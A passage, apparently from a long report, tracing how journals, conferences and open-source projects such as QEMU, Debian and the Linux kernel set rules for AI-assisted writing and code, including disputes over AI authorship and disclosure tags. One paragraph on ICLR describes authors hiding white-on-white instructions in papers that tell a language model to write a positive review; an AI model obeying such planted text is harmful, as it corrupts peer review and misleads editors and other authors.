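The largest count of the results comes from He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*. They used language models to classify the author guidelines of 5,114 journals in the top quarter of their fields by citation ranking, and settled disagreements between the models by hand. In January 2025 the journals divided as follows:

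- 3,556 allowed AI and required disclosure;
- 1,529 had no identifiable policy on AI-generated text;
- 27 prohibited authors from using it;
- 2 allowed it without requiring disclosure.

About 70 per cent therefore had a policy, and nearly all of those had the same one. By October 2025 almost 800 more journals required disclosure, which would bring the share to about 85 per cent. Part of the increase may come from a change of method, since He and Bu reviewed policies by hand in January and with a web crawler in October. Their sample also leaves out lower-ranked journals, which may have fewer staff to write policies. A journal's adoption of a policy is a poor guide to what its authors do, because He and Bu found that hardly any papers declared AI use.

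Computer science was especially quick to introduce such policies, since its researchers had helped to build the tools, but many of its conferences still have none. Of the 65 leading conferences that Mohapatra and Pruthi checked in 2026, 35 had disclosure rules, and 29 of these borrowed closely from AAAI, ACL, ACM or IEEE. These societies serve as models for conferences, as COPE and ICMJE do for journals. Using the Internet Archive, Mohapatra and Pruthi found that each of the four policies had been revised between one and four times since early 2023. All the revisions were minor, although AI systems went from drafting paragraphs to running experiments in that time.

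Mohapatra and Pruthi cite two earlier studies with similar findings. Ganjavi and colleagues found that early AI policies were common among publishers and journals but differed on when and how to disclose AI use. Nahar and colleagues (2025) found that more computer science conferences adopted rules for authors between 2023 and 2025, but that the rules varied in leniency and penalties.

ICLR's chairs derived their 2026 rules from the conference's own code of ethics rather than borrowing them. The code already required authors to acknowledge all contributions and forbade false claims. It also allows organisers to reject papers that violate it, so ICLR's AI rules carried a penalty from the start. Most journals that adopted an umbrella body's statement got a disclosure requirement with no stated consequence for ignoring it.

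### Separate rules for reviewers

Authors can decide whether to give their own work to an AI system, but reviewers handle other people's unpublished work. WAME's May 2023 revision added a recommendation that reviewers and editors tell authors, and each other, about any use of chatbots. Zielinski and colleagues also warned that chatbots retain what users type, so giving one an author's manuscript breaches confidentiality. In November 2023, Science banned reviewers from using AI, also because of confidentiality, and ICMJE added guidance on AI in the review process in January 2024. According to RheumNow's summary, JAMA's updated guidance forbids entering manuscripts or reviewers' comments into any external AI platform.

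Confidentiality is a weak basis for a permanent ban, because technical or contractual arrangements can remove the problem. For example, a journal could run a model on its own computers or pay a provider to keep no data. ICMJE allows for such arrangements in its current wording, which instructs reviewers not to upload a manuscript to systems "where confidentiality cannot be assured" unless the authors give explicit permission.

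The other objection is that reviewing consists of expert judgement, and it applies even when the software is secure. Vinson and Kmec noted that authors expect an expert to review their work. Many researchers seem to agree. In a Nature survey of 5,229 academics that Mirończuk cites, more than 60 per cent rejected letting AI write an initial review report, while 57 per cent accepted using it to help a human reviewer, for example by answering questions about the manuscript. ICML's more permissive policy for reviewers similarly distinguishes between understanding a paper and judging it.

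ICLR's 2026 rules allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it, but held them responsible for what the models wrote. Reviewers who passed on a model's falsehoods, or who broke confidentiality by using one, risked sanctions that could include rejection of all their own submissions. The chairs applied the same reasoning to instructions that some authors had hidden in their papers, such as white text on a white background telling a language model to write a positive review. If the instructions worked, the chairs would hold both the author and the reviewer responsible for collusion.

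### The authorship dispute in mathematics

The ban on AI authors had few drawbacks while chatbots mainly helped with prose. It became contentious in 2026, when AI companies began announcing proofs that their systems had produced.

In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. A working group of 16 then spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration asks mathematicians to include a section in each paper disclosing the tools they used, and it reserves credit and responsibility for humans.

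One of the working group's reasons was that mathematics judges people on merit, which requires results to belong to specific authors who take credit for them and answer for their correctness. Another was that language models draw on published mathematics without properly citing it, so an AI byline would hide the "collective human labor behind a result". The group also objected to companies announcing results in press releases, where they can exaggerate the contribution of their tools and undervalue earlier human work. Harris, one of the 16, wrote in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that the main goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding, and that publicity about AI milestones obscures this goal.

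Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

When OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, it defended its practice in a statement that Harris reproduces in *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on his blog Silicon Reckoner. The company expressed respect for the Declaration's signers but argued that attribution should reflect how a result came about. In its view, naming people as the authors of a proof that an AI system had produced alone would give a false picture of what the system did and of what human intellectual work is. OpenAI's staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs for the proof checker Lean, and they took responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

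Harris accepts that restricting authorship to humans is a political choice and doesn't follow from the concept of an author, but he sees OpenAI's position as political too. Another of the Declaration's authors told him privately that OpenAI was cleverly taking "all responsibility and no credit". Harris also pointed out that ACM requires every author to be "an identifiable human being" and does not currently permit collective authorship, so OpenAI would have to name people to publish any of the ten papers in an ACM journal.

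A commenter on Harris's post argued that credit and blame belong together. Holding software accountable has no effect on the software, the commenter said, and a company that wants credit for its system's good results should accept liability for the bad ones. Another commenter agreed that responsibility is why an AI system cannot be the only author, but argued that it should be allowed on the byline beside human authors. ACM already makes every author responsible for the whole paper, so the humans would answer for the AI's part anyway, and the commenter wanted ACM to change its criteria to allow AI co-authors.

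COPE's 2023 argument about legal status rules out Claude as an author, but not OpenAI, because a company can hold copyright and declare a conflict of interest. The stronger objection to a company byline is that it doesn't identify a person who understands the proof.

Rules that allow only human authors have a gap too. ACM also requires each author to have made a substantial intellectual contribution, and ICMJE has a similar condition. If an AI system devised a proof alone and a person merely submitted it, the system would be ineligible because it isn't human and the person because they hadn't contributed enough, so nobody could properly sign the paper. ICLR's chairs addressed this case in their 2026 rules by requiring a human author for accountability even when a language model had produced all of the research. OpenAI would call that byline a misrepresentation. But ICLR also requires authors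 to disclose what the model did, so readers could learn who did the work from the disclosure statement instead of the byline, provided the human author filled it in honestly.

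## How open-source projects adopted their AI rules

Journals settled the authorship question within weeks. Open-source projects wrote their AI rules later, and their first concern was whether they had the right to distribute AI-assisted code under their licences. Two of the best-known early rules, both from 2024, were bans based at least partly on uncertainty about copyright. Most projects that have written rules since then allow AI under conditions.

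### The bans of 2024

Gentoo is a Linux distribution, an operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of separately developed programs. On 27 February 2024 the developer Michał Górny proposed on Gentoo's mailing list that the project ban contributors from using ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and similar tools for code, documentation, messages and bug reports. He argued that companies train the models on huge amounts of copyrighted material, so the output might include something Gentoo could not legally use. He also argued that the models are good at producing plausible nonsense that Gentoo could not count on every contributor to notice. Finally, he objected to the companies' ethics, citing their disregard for copyright, their energy use and the excuse they give employers for layoffs.

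In *RFC*, a reply on the same list, Johnson (2024) agreed that quality was a serious problem but opposed an outright ban. He wanted a temporary ban while courts settled the law, followed by a policy on safe use. He thought AI could probably already write ebuilds, the scripts that build Gentoo's packages, with fewer rule violations than most contributors. Johnson was president of the Gentoo Foundation and disclosed that he worked for a company that rents out computing power for AI.

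The Gentoo Council unanimously approved Górny's original wording on 14 April, as he announced in *AI policy approved* (Górny, 2024). The policy forbids "any content that has been created with the assistance of" AI language tools, but the council can revisit it if somebody makes the case for a tool without copyright, ethical and quality concerns. Górny had limited the proposal to Gentoo's own content because the project doesn't control the developers whose programs it packages, so Gentoo's users can still receive AI-assisted code in those programs.

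NetBSD, another free operating system, extended an existing rule a month later. Its developers may not commit "tainted code". If they commit code they did not write, they must check that its licence allows free distribution and confirm with the author that the author wrote all of it and copied nothing. The addition, in NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024), treats code from a language model as tainted unless the project's core group approves it in writing beforehand. Hackaday's *NetBSD Bans AI-Generated Code From Commits* (2024) traced the addition to licensing concerns. It follows from the older rule, because a developer cannot rely on a model's answer about whether it copied anything.

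### The copyright argument and the reply

QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer run software written for another, made the most detailed legal case for a ban. QEMU developer Daniel Berrangé first proposed it in November 2023 as a patch to the project's documentation. Other developers reviewed the patch as they would review code, and QEMU adopted the third version in June 2025.

The argument depends on the Developer Certificate of Origin, which every QEMU contributor accepts by signing off a patch. QEMU's *Code provenance* states that contributors must fully understand the copyright and licence status of what they submit to sign off truthfully. Companies train models on code under many licences, some of them incompatible with QEMU's, and the law on the models' output is unsettled. Contributors who submit a model's output therefore have little basis for certifying that any earlier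 work in it has a suitable licence. They also cannot use the certificate's clause for code that somebody else has certified, because a model cannot certify anything. In *define policy forbidding use of AI code generators*, Berrangé considered such a sign-off not credible for these reasons. He expected the tools and the law to mature, and preferred to start with a strict rule and relax it later.

A separate worry is that nobody owns AI-generated code. Johnson pointed out that the US Copyright Office would not register purely AI-generated work, and feared that a large amount of unmarked AI-generated code might weaken the copyright in the rest of a project. This matters most to projects with "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. The requirement relies on copyright, so it cannot be enforced on code that has no copyright holder.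 *Humane post-AI policy for live coding software development* (McLean, 2026) presents the rules of Strudel, a tool for making music with code, which give this worry as one reason to refuse AI-generated work.

The best-known reply, the Linux company Red Hat's *AI-assisted development and open source*, argues that the certificate has never required every line to be somebody's personal creative work. Source files already mix protected and unprotected material, and an open-source licence covers only the protected parts. In Red Hat's view, the purpose of the certificate is responsibility, meaning that the signer believes they may submit the code and has taken some care to check. Red Hat also reports no credible evidence that widely used tools systematically reproduce substantial parts of their training data. It compares the fear that they do to an older fear that contributors would "launder" proprietary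 code into open-source projects, which proved unfounded. It acknowledges its commercial interest in AI.

The reply is more convincing for unowned code than for copied code, because copying can go unnoticed and the signature only determines who is responsible for it.

Bonzini (2026), in *relax policy on AI-generated contributions*, a patch proposed in May, tried to move QEMU between these positions. Bonzini, who works for Red Hat, accepted that the certificate is about the legal right to contribute and has nothing to do with creativity. He noted that projects accepting AI-assisted code had not met serious legal trouble. But he did not think that careful contributors could reliably catch copied code, and a community of individual developers lacks a company's lawyers. Even an unfounded dispute would distract QEMU for a long time. He therefore proposed allowing AI where a copyright problem would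 be easy to undo and unlikely to spread:

- mechanical changes, preferably with a conventional tool;
- bug fixes of up to 20 lines, not counting tests;
- documentation and code comments;
- tests.

Anything larger would need a maintainer's agreement. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected that individual maintainers should not be able to waive the limit if its aim is to reduce how much code the project might have to remove. Michael Tsirkin answered that a maintainer can sometimes judge that code is too specific to QEMU to be an accidental copy. Maydell was also doubtful about documentation, because code has to compile and pass tests while only human readers check prose. He added that documentation should record what the developers intended, which a model cannot recover from the code. Tsirkin was enthusiastic about better English from contributors who aren't native speakers.

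### The wave of 2026

In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) measured how far rules had spread by the summer of 2026. They searched the 2,000 most-starred GitHub repositories for files devoted to AI policy, mentions of AI in contribution guides, and policies in the configuration files that coding agents read. After removing false hits by hand, they had 245 repositories. They added 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Apache Software Foundation, the Linux kernel and the compiler project LLVM, for a total of 281 policies. Each author classified a third of them. In a check on 30 policies, two authors agreed on 90 per cent of the labels.

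They found that:

- 83.3 per cent permit or encourage AI in code contributions, and 14.9 per cent forbid it;
- 67.3 per cent require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding, reviewing and testing the code;
- 48.8 per cent require disclosure, and 4.6 per cent state that it is unnecessary;
- 27.8 per cent forbid AI in comments and discussions, twice as many as permit it.

Many maintainers accept AI-generated code but want to talk to a person. The maintainers of the package manager Nix, for example, write that "Human communication must remain human".

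To find out when projects adopted their policies, Hora and colleagues searched the 10,000 most popular repositories for files that contain only an AI policy. They found 92, of which 8 were from 2025 and 84 from 2026. The change was less sudden than these counts suggest, because some maintainers moved an existing rule from a general guide into a new file. In the 67-project study by Yang and colleagues, which stopped in February 2026, the median adoption date was November 2025. The growth still coincides with the spread of coding agents, which Hora and colleagues estimate were used in close to 30 per cent of GitHub projects in early 2026.

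Maintainers had revised the rules in 51 per cent of the 92 files at least once. Only 31 of the 196 recorded changes came with a clear explanation. Of those 31, eight tightened quality controls, seven concerned disclosure, five strengthened human accountability, five made the policy easier to find, three restricted AI further, and three extended the rules to new activities, such as reviews written by AI.

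Three other collections give a similar picture, although their figures are not directly comparable. The analyst firm RedMonk compiled *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* by hand, and the list grew from 32 organisations to 70 as readers sent in policies the firm had missed. A later version covers 86 organisations, 72 of them with formal policies.

| Study | How it found projects | Number | Stance on AI |
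|---|---|---|---|
| Hora and Robbes | 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories | 118 policies | 78% allow it, 22% discourage it |
| Hora and colleagues | 2,000 most popular repositories, plus 36 chosen projects and organisations | 281 policies | 83.3% allow it in code, 14.9% forbid it |
| Yang and colleagues | 800 most popular repositories, then links from their policy discussions | 67 projects | 14 treat AI work as inadmissible, 40 set AI-specific conditions, 13 rely on ordinary quality rules |
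| RedMonk | Own search and readers' tips | 86 organisations | Most formal policies permit it |

Projects are probably not becoming more restrictive, as Hora and colleagues infer from the rise from 78 to 83.3 per cent, but the two figures are weak evidence of a trend. The earlier study grouped projects that discourage AI with those that ban it. The later one also searched agent configuration files, which are most likely to exist in projects whose maintainers already use agents. Yang and colleagues did not try to estimate how common each stance is, and a list built from readers' tips over-represents projects whose rules people have talked about.

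The surveys agree more on motives. RedMonk rated how strongly each policy emphasised quality, copyright and ethics, and found that most put reviewers' workload and code quality ahead of legal risk. The ratings are one firm's interpretation, but they fit the complaints about review that Yang and colleagues collected. RedMonk also found that bans had spread from system software to desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP, and to game engines. Some permissive policies still consider copyright when setting a threshold for trivial changes. The game engine Godot, for example, presumes that changes of fewer than 15 lines are trivial, partly because changes that small generally cannot be copyrighted.

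### Node.js, LLVM and Debian

Both the licensing argument and the review argument came up in Node.js. Over Christmas 2025 Matteo Collina, a member of its technical steering committee, used Claude Code to build a virtual file system, which lets a program treat data in memory as if it were files on disk. InfoQ's *NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions* (2026) reported that the pull request had about 19,000 lines across 100 files. Collina disclosed the tool from the start. He wrote in *The DCO Debate* (2026), in his newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, that he had designed the architecture, checked every line and would never have found time for the work without AI.

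A fellow Node.js collaborator objected that nobody could properly sign off such code. The collaborator argued that calling Claude an assistive tool didn't settle the code's licence, since the command that copies files is also a tool and nobody would accept copied code on that ground. The collaborator then started the petition *No AI code in Node.js Core*, which more than 80 developers signed. It asked the steering committee to vote against AI-assisted development and to refuse AI-generated rewrites of the core. It appealed to reputation as well as law, on the ground that millions of servers run code that people had written carefully by hand.

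The OpenJS Foundation, the legal home of Node.js, consulted its lawyers and told the project that it had no objection to contributors signing off AI-assisted work. It adopted a general policy on 27 March 2026. Collina had cited the foundation, Red Hat and the Linux kernel as three independent bodies that agreed with him, but they were not fully independent. OpenJS Foundation's *AI Coding Assistants Policy* (2026) follows the kernel's rules closely: only people may sign off, the human submitter reviews the code and checks its licence, and an "Assisted-by" line names the tool. It also states the same aim as the kernel's rules, to "track the evolving role of AI in the development process". About seven months later, the kernel's developers decided to drop the "Assisted-by" line.

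Collina expected the steering committee to vote on disclosure, and Node.js (2026) included AI contributions in its London collaborator summit. The project's later draft policy aligns with the foundation's. It lets contributors use any tool, as long as they understand every change and can explain why it is an improvement without pointing to the AI. The petitioners had wanted a rule about code, but the draft is closer to a rule about people.

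LLVM, a collection of compiler tools that many programming languages use, centred its rule on human review. Contributors may use AI, but they must read and review its output before asking anyone else to. Hora and colleagues point to a public argument among LLVM's developers about how the policy fits the project's code of conduct and everyday practice. The policy creates tension because reviewers cannot observe whether contributors have read their own patches, so a reviewer who suspects that someone hasn't must make an accusation that is hard to prove.

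In Adventures in Nodeland, Collina proposed testing for human review by asking whether the contributor can explain the design, respond to feedback without asking the AI again, and maintain the code a year later. A reviewer can check the first two in conversation, but this takes up time that the rule was meant to save. The Rust compiler team instead let reviewers reject burdensome pull requests outright, without having to establish whether the contributor had read the patch.

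Debian, on which Ubuntu and many other distributions are based, decided its AI rules by general resolution, a vote of all its developers that can overrule the project's officers. Apart from yearly leadership elections, the developers had last held such a vote in 2023 (Debian, *General Resolution*, 2026). They discussed proposals on language models in July 2026 and had rejected an outright ban by the end of August. The new policy allows AI-assisted contributions and encourages disclosure without requiring it (Pogorelec, *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, 2026). Contributors must review, test and fix what they submit, and must not give sensitive data or credentials to outside AI services (Smith, *Debian's AI Vote Bets on Accountability Instead of a Ban*, 2026).

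The argument continued after the vote. joeyh (2026) pointed out on social media that a language model had largely written the winning text, and linked to a July message on Debian's voting list. The text's own terms would allow this if its human sponsors had checked it and took responsibility for it. Prakash (2026), in *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community*, expected other projects to follow Debian and accept AI. Some have since moved to ban it instead. After a discussion in September, a developer of the mapping program QGIS proposed a strict ban in a pull request, nyalldawson's *Add QEP428* (2026), and Strudel published its ban in October.

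### Copied text and default trailers

Much of the wording in these policies comes from other projects. The ban that Hora and Robbes quote from PostgREST, a tool that puts a web interface on a database, matches Gentoo's almost word for word. In August 2025 zyxhere (2025) quoted Gentoo's ban on the mailing list of musl, a C library for Linux, while its developers were drafting their own rule. The maintainers of the Python package manager uv and of rust-analyzer, a code-analysis tool, both require "a human in the loop who understands the work produced by AI". Policies that welcome AI contributions share wording too. Both OpenClaw, an autonomous agent, and the text editor Plate use the phrase "AI PRs are first-class citizens here".

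Projects that borrow policy text often change its effect. Bonzini's *clarify the scope of AI exceptions*, another patch for QEMU, reused a passage from the OpenInfra Foundation and replaced only the word "commit" with "submission", because QEMU takes changes by email. Strudel made larger changes to the policy of GCC, a widely used compiler, which McLean says it took "as a kind of starting point". Both policies require submitters to understand their changes and answer questions about them, and neither restricts contributors' private use of AI. But GCC's *AI Policy* provides for contributions with AI-generated content, which must carry an "Assisted-by" line, while Strudel declines them all. Strudel's maintainers also added aims that GCC's excerpted rules on transparency and accountability do not cover, such as protecting contributors' motivation and well-being.

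Ready-made policies may make this copying more systematic. AI Contribution Policies' *Human Voice* (2026), published in September, is a template that allows AI-generated code but requires people to write their own issues, descriptions and comments. Each copy ends with the template's version number and date, so readers can trace where a project's rule came from, which most earlier borrowing did not allow.

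Some coding agents add a "Co-authored-by" line by default, even in projects that have no AI rule, so maintainers have to decide whether they want it. Kafka, a data-streaming system, accepts that line or a similar one. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, forbids it and requires "Assisted-by" with the names of the agent and model. QEMU's proposed rule rejects both and requires "AI-used-for", followed by a word such as "tests" or "research", because Bonzini thought reviewers needed to know what the AI did more than which product the contributor used.

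Maintainers object to the default partly because of what "co-author" implies. daily.dev's *Assisted-by* explains that the term suggests a legal personhood that AI lacks, while "Assisted-by" keeps the human as author for the purposes of the certificate. It describes "Assisted-by" as an emerging convention and names six projects that use it, including the kernel, Fedora and LLVM. Hora and colleagues found no convention across their much larger sample. Of the 105 disclosure locations they counted in the policies, 68 were pull request descriptions and only 28 were commit messages, so most projects that specify a location don't depend on a trailer.

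Some projects now write instructions for AI agents. The maintainers of SHAP, a library for explaining machine-learning predictions, include a file that has Claude record whether it wrote the code on its own, followed a person's direction or only gave advice. This works only for contributors who use Claude and leave the file in place.

### How this differs from publishing

A few publishers and editors' associations wrote most journals' AI rules in 2023. By January 2025 about 70 per cent of leading journals had a policy, and it was nearly always the same one. More than a year later, Hora and colleagues found rules in 245 of 2,000 popular repositories, or about 12 per cent. Their search missed rules that projects keep on other websites, but those alone can't explain such a large gap between journals and repositories.

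Software foundations could have set shared rules for their projects, as ICMJE and COPE did for journals, and some tried. Shaposhnik's *ASF Legal Committee Issues Generative AI Guidance to Contributors* presented guidance for the Apache Software Foundation that concentrated on intellectual property. Foundations have good reason to start there, since they may have to answer for a project's licence. But they don't review the patches, and their projects still write their own rules about quality and disclosure. Kafka and the data-processing system Flink both belong to Apache, but Kafka asks for a commit trailer, and Flink warns that reviewers will close AI-generated work that its author has not refined. OpenJS only "strongly recommended" attribution, and Red Hat thinks each project should choose for itself.

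Without a central text, projects differ much more than journals do in their AI rules. Only 27 of the 5,114 journals that He and Bu examined prohibited AI-generated text, whereas about 15 per cent of the software policies forbid AI code. Licensing concerns probably explain part of the difference, since a project must be able to redistribute and modify its code for as long as anyone uses it. Volunteers also have to deal with bad patches themselves, while journal reviewers mostly don't have to maintain the papers they accept.

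Projects also revise their AI policies faster than the computing societies do. The four main societies had made only minor revisions since 2023, while half of the projects' dedicated policy files, most of them less than a year old, had already changed. The maintainers of NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, replaced their ban on AI-generated pull requests with guidance for agents. Anyone who can edit a project's code can usually propose an edit to its AI policy in the same way, and the people who review patches decide whether to accept it.

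This flexibility makes it harder for contributors to follow the rules across projects. Journals usually ask for similar disclosure statements, even if they want them in different places. But a developer who leaves an agent's default co-author line in a commit satisfies Kafka's rule and breaks RustPython's.

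## The Linux kernel's AI tag, from adoption to the decision to drop it

Linux kernel developers first proposed a tag for AI-assisted patches in July 2025, adopted one in January 2026 and agreed to drop it that October. They argued mostly on public mailing lists, so the reasons on each side are on record, including those of people who changed their minds.

### The proposals of July 2025

Steve Rostedt, a kernel maintainer, accepted a patch from Sasha Levin, who later wrote the kernel's rules on AI. Rostedt learned from an article on LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, that a language model had written the patch. He wrote that if he had known, he would have examined it more thoroughly and caught a very minor mistake in it.

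The first proposal for a tag came on 24 July, when Gilbert (2025), in *(AI?) Tool disclosure tag*, suggested a "Generated-by" line for any patch where an automated system had produced "a substantial part". The line would cover AI and older programs such as Coccinelle, which makes the same mechanical edit across many files. Gilbert wanted it to help developers trace copyright problems and find a tool's other patches if the tool proved prone to a particular mistake. He also thought the requirement might prompt people to admit using AI. Some open-source projects ban AI-generated code, so they would need to know which kernel code they could import.

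Konstantin Ryabitsev objected that naming a tool does not show how somebody used it. He preferred a sentence in the cover letter, which introduces a series of patches and does not become part of the code's permanent history. Kees Cook agreed at first and asked what automation would use the tag. Levin proposed the existing "Co-developed-by" tag, which normally needs a matching sign-off from the co-developer. Software cannot give one, so David Hildenbrand and Ryabitsev suggested a new tag, "Assisted-by".

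Some developers wanted the information only while they reviewed a patch, and others wanted a permanent record. As Corbet reported that August, Jakub Kicinski thought naming tools in the permanent record was "just free advertising". Cook came to favour the record because it would let developers find every patch made with a particular tool. Laurent Pinchart expected it to help with copyright problems too.

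Nobody settled how much AI help should require disclosure. Levin asked whether a developer would have to credit a code checker that proposes a one-line fix, and whether it would matter if the checker applied the fix itself. Rostedt suggested crediting AI whenever a developer would credit a colleague for the same help. As a simpler test, he suggested disclosing AI use if the AI had created any algorithm in the patch.

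### How the tag became policy

In November 2025, kernel developers were also drafting a guide to tool-generated content in general. Torvalds (2025) wrote in that discussion that the rules should not treat AI as special. Contributors should disclose that a patch was tool-assisted and explain how they used the tool.

The kernel's leading maintainers discussed AI at their Maintainers Summit in Tokyo that December. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that a human must answer for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose tool use. Levin promised to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it.

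Levin (2025) posted a first version, *add AI Coding Assistants section*, on 13 December as an addition to the kernel's README, the introductory file at the top of the source code. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and also writes for LWN, worried that such material would dominate a file intended for humans. Levin moved it to a separate document, *AI Coding Assistants*, and left a note in the README, marked "CRITICAL", telling language models to read the new document. Corbet commented "Nobody screamed" when he merged the document on 6 January 2026.

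Levin's text reserved the sign-off for humans and required submitters to review the code and check its licence, rules that the OpenJS Foundation later followed. Contributions "should" also carry a tag with the agent's name, the model version and any specialised analysis tools, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse". Levin's only stated purpose for the tag was to track AI's changing role in kernel development, and he set no minimum amount of AI help for using it. The kernel's guide to submitting patches was stricter. Contributors "need to acknowledge" any advanced coding tool they use, and failing to do so "may impede the acceptance of your work".

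The day after Corbet merged the document, Torvalds (2026) turned down a request from Lorenzo Stoakes, a memory-management maintainer, for wording aimed at low-quality AI submissions. PC Gamer took the headline *There is *zero* point in talking about AI slop* from his answer. He argued that documentation could not solve the problem because the people who send such patches don't label them. The same reasoning counts against using a disclosure tag to catch bad patches, though Torvalds did not oppose the tag then.

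Contributors can run a script called checkpatch to find formatting mistakes before they send a patch. On 10 March, two months after the tag became policy, Van Assche (2026) reported that the script gave a warning when contributors used the tag. Levin (2026) had posted a patch to add support by the next day. The policy document shipped with Linux 7.0 in April.

### Keep, shorten or remove

On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming models advertised proprietary products and added little useful information. The next day Jeff Layton proposed deleting the requirement because not everyone followed it, it was free advertising, and nobody had explained why the project wanted the data. He said he had no strong preference, but wanted to understand the intended uses if the tag stayed.

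Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, replied "please do not do this", and Stoakes (2026) quoted and supported him. Kroah-Hartman did not care which model people named, and told them to make up a name if they liked. He wanted to know whether a contributor had used a language model so he could review the patch accordingly. If he suspected undeclared use, he could ask, and a contributor who lied would be to blame. Stoakes said the tag made it quicker and easier to talk to contributors about AI, since people can get upset when a maintainer raises the subject first. He also thought it might provide incomplete data on bug rates with and without AI.

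These arguments mostly support telling reviewers about AI use, and a permanent tag is only one way to do that. Pinchart (2026) told Stoakes that he used the information to decide how to review a patch and how much priority to give it, so he needed it at submission and slightly preferred to leave it out of the kernel's history. Layton suggested putting it in the cover letter or, for a single patch, in the space for comments that git discards, where a contributor could also explain how they had used AI. Stoakes answered that a maintainer can spot and search for a standard tag immediately, which is harder with "vague paragraphs".

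Almost everyone accepted the complaint about advertising, but the shorter line would no longer let developers find all the patches from one tool. Finding them was a main reason in 2025 for having a permanent record. Theodore Ts'o noted in a July message that the coding agent was becoming as relevant as the model, because developers can run different models in the same agent.

The missing threshold was harder to fix. Burkov (2026) listed seven levels of assistance and asked which of them called for the tag:

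| What the contributor used AI for | Burkov's own practice |
|---|---|
| Producing the whole patch from a single request | Tag |
| Writing the patch, with the contributor carefully reviewing every line | Tag |
| Exploring possible designs, with the contributor writing the code | No tag so far |
| Debugging or reproducing a problem, with the contributor writing the fix after fully understanding it | No tag so far |
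| Reviewing a patch that the contributor wrote | No tag so far |
| Researching some existing code while writing a patch | No tag needed |
| Learning something from the AI summary above Google's search results | No tag needed |

He feared that tagging the middle three would make almost every patch "AI-assisted" and the label meaningless. He offered to start tagging them if other developers thought he should, and suspected that the ambiguity was one reason they disagreed about the tag's value. The first two rows also show that a reviewer could learn little from the tag, because an unread patch and one that its submitter had checked line by line would carry the same words.

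Several developers therefore wanted to record what the AI had done. In an exchange between Brauner and Pinchart, the sample comments to follow "LLM" ranged from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Pinchart said he would support such a tag, and thought most people in the discussion considered how the AI was used the most important information. Ryabitsev (2026) had already tried something similar and found it easy to teach a coding agent to write "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". If an agent diagnosed a crash and wrote the tests while a person wrote the fix, his format would give "LLM [triage, tests]", so a reviewer would know to check the diagnosis.

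Vlastimil Babka, who works on memory management, thought no wording would make the rule work, because maintainers could not enforce it. A contributor can deny using AI even when a patch shows many signs of it, and the maintainer cannot prove otherwise. He believed this had already happened in his part of the kernel. The rule therefore penalises people who disclose AI use, because they face extra scrutiny that those who deny it avoid. He wanted to drop the tag and let maintainers give low priority to anything they perceived as AI slop, without fear of being called irresponsible.

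Pinchart replied that contributors who don't disclose their AI use can be penalized too. Kernel development depends largely on trust, and maintainers can demand more from a contributor who deceives them, or refuse the patches outright. He admitted he could not tell which penalty was larger, and said people could call him naive for hoping that most contributors who knew the rule would follow it. His argument works best for regular contributors, since someone sending a single patch has much less reason to worry about their reputation.

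Corbet then gave the first count of tagged commits, which was 706, or about 5 per cent, in the first release candidate of Linux 7.2. He wrote that the project should either find a serious way to enforce the rule or drop it, since a rule that everybody ignores is "less than useful". Brauner had meanwhile proposed a third option, in which the kernel would have no general rule but each subsystem, a part of the kernel with its own maintainers, could set its own.

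On 22 July, Corbet (2026) recirculated Brauner's shorter line in *simplify attribution*. He was nervous about applying it because he did not think it was his job to set such policy, so he asked the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, where the document had originated, whether it agreed. He reported that at least one maintainer was stripping the tags from patches before applying them, and asked whether the shorter line would end that practice. Hildenbrand and Mauro Carvalho Chehab approved the change. Koolstra supported it too, but wondered whether to wait for a fuller revision after the next Maintainers Summit.

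### The decision in Prague

About 30 maintainers met in Prague on 8 October and spent most of the day discussing language models. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) relays LWN's account of the meeting. Some contributors had never read the disclosure rule, and others knew it but didn't disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash. Few maintainers were asking submitters about AI. Corbet repeated that the project should enforce the requirement or drop it. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed to admit using AI tools, and worried that a compulsory tag might discourage them from using the tools at all. Brauner considered the tag pointless by then. Shuah Khan still found it useful, but the group agreed to drop it.

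Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. Once most patches involve AI, a reviewer learns more from a declaration that somebody worked without it than from a declaration that they used it. ICLR's 2027 template already has authors list the tasks they did without AI.

Levin posted a patch on 9 October to remove the tag from the documentation. His revised version also removes it from checkpatch, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). He argued that maintainers could not reliably tell from the tag whether a contributor had used AI, since many people did not know the rule and others deliberately ignored it. Kroah-Hartman, who had pleaded for the tag in July, now supported removing it. The Summit's plan to move the information to the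 cover letter would still give him the signal he had asked for, if contributors provide it.

### What the 10 per cent figure shows

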